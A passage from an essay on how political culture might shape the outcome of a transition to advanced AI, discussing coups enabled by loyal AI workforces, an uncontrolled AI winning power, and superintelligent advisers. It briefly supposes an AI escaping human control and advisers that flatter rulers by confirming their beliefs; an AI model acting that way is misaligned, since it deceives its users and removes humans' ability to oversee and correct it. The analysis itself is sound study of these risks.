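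These cases suggest that a victor could change the culture of the people it defeated, even without designing new minds. They also make the contrast between American and Chinese hegemony harder to interpret. The Chinese Communist Party moved from Mao's fanaticism to pragmatic technocracy within decades, and one analysis found that 40% of its members believe in feng shui, which conflicts with Marxist materialism. A Chinese victory might spread the current leadership's preferences more than inherited Chinese culture or official party doctrine.

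A fast AI transition would leave less time for such changes. Suppose that a gap in attitudes closes at a steady rate over 30 years. If somebody builds an AGI-enforced order after five years, five-sixths of the gap will remain. A political culture could therefore have a lasting effect even if it survives only until someone writes it into the AIs.

### How culture might drop out

A small group could seize power against the norms of its own society. The Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the vote in the election held weeks after their 1917 coup, and they dissolved the elected assembly in January 1918. The Nazi Party won 2.6% of the German vote in 1928, and Hitler became chancellor less than five years later. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that most fanatical leaders gained power through coups or revolutions. A loyal AI workforce could make such takeovers easier. Political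 culture would then matter mainly before a takeover, through the laws and habits that affect a coup's chance of success.

An AI that no human controlled might also win. Its values would come from its training, and human culture would affect them only indirectly, through the training data and the developers' attempts to shape the AI. Two countries with very different political cultures might produce similar uncontrolled AIs if they used similar methods.

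Finally, advice from superintelligent AIs might change people's minds. Leaders from different cultures could discover that they had misunderstood history or economics, or that their moral beliefs rested on a mistake.

Whether such advice would lead them to agree is an open question. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* quotes Carlsmith, who asks how much people's values differ and whether they would still differ after reflection. The post argues that some people's values might remain incompatible with an excellent future even then. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus finds it plausible that some religious or political fanatics would see giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil. They might then use AGI to make the world fit those beliefs.

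Leaders also choose what to ask their advisers. MacAskill expects superintelligent advisers to tell rulers exactly how they can pursue their ideology or their own interests for as long as they like. An adviser that flattered its user, as many chatbots do today, would confirm whatever the user already believed.

While powers still compete, a government that forces its AIs to share its false beliefs may lose to a rival whose AIs look for the truth. To avoid this, a fanatical government might allow honest reasoning about weapons and production but forbid it on other subjects, as the Soviet Union did to some extent. A government that had already won would have no rival to fear, and could go on believing almost anything that did not threaten its survival.
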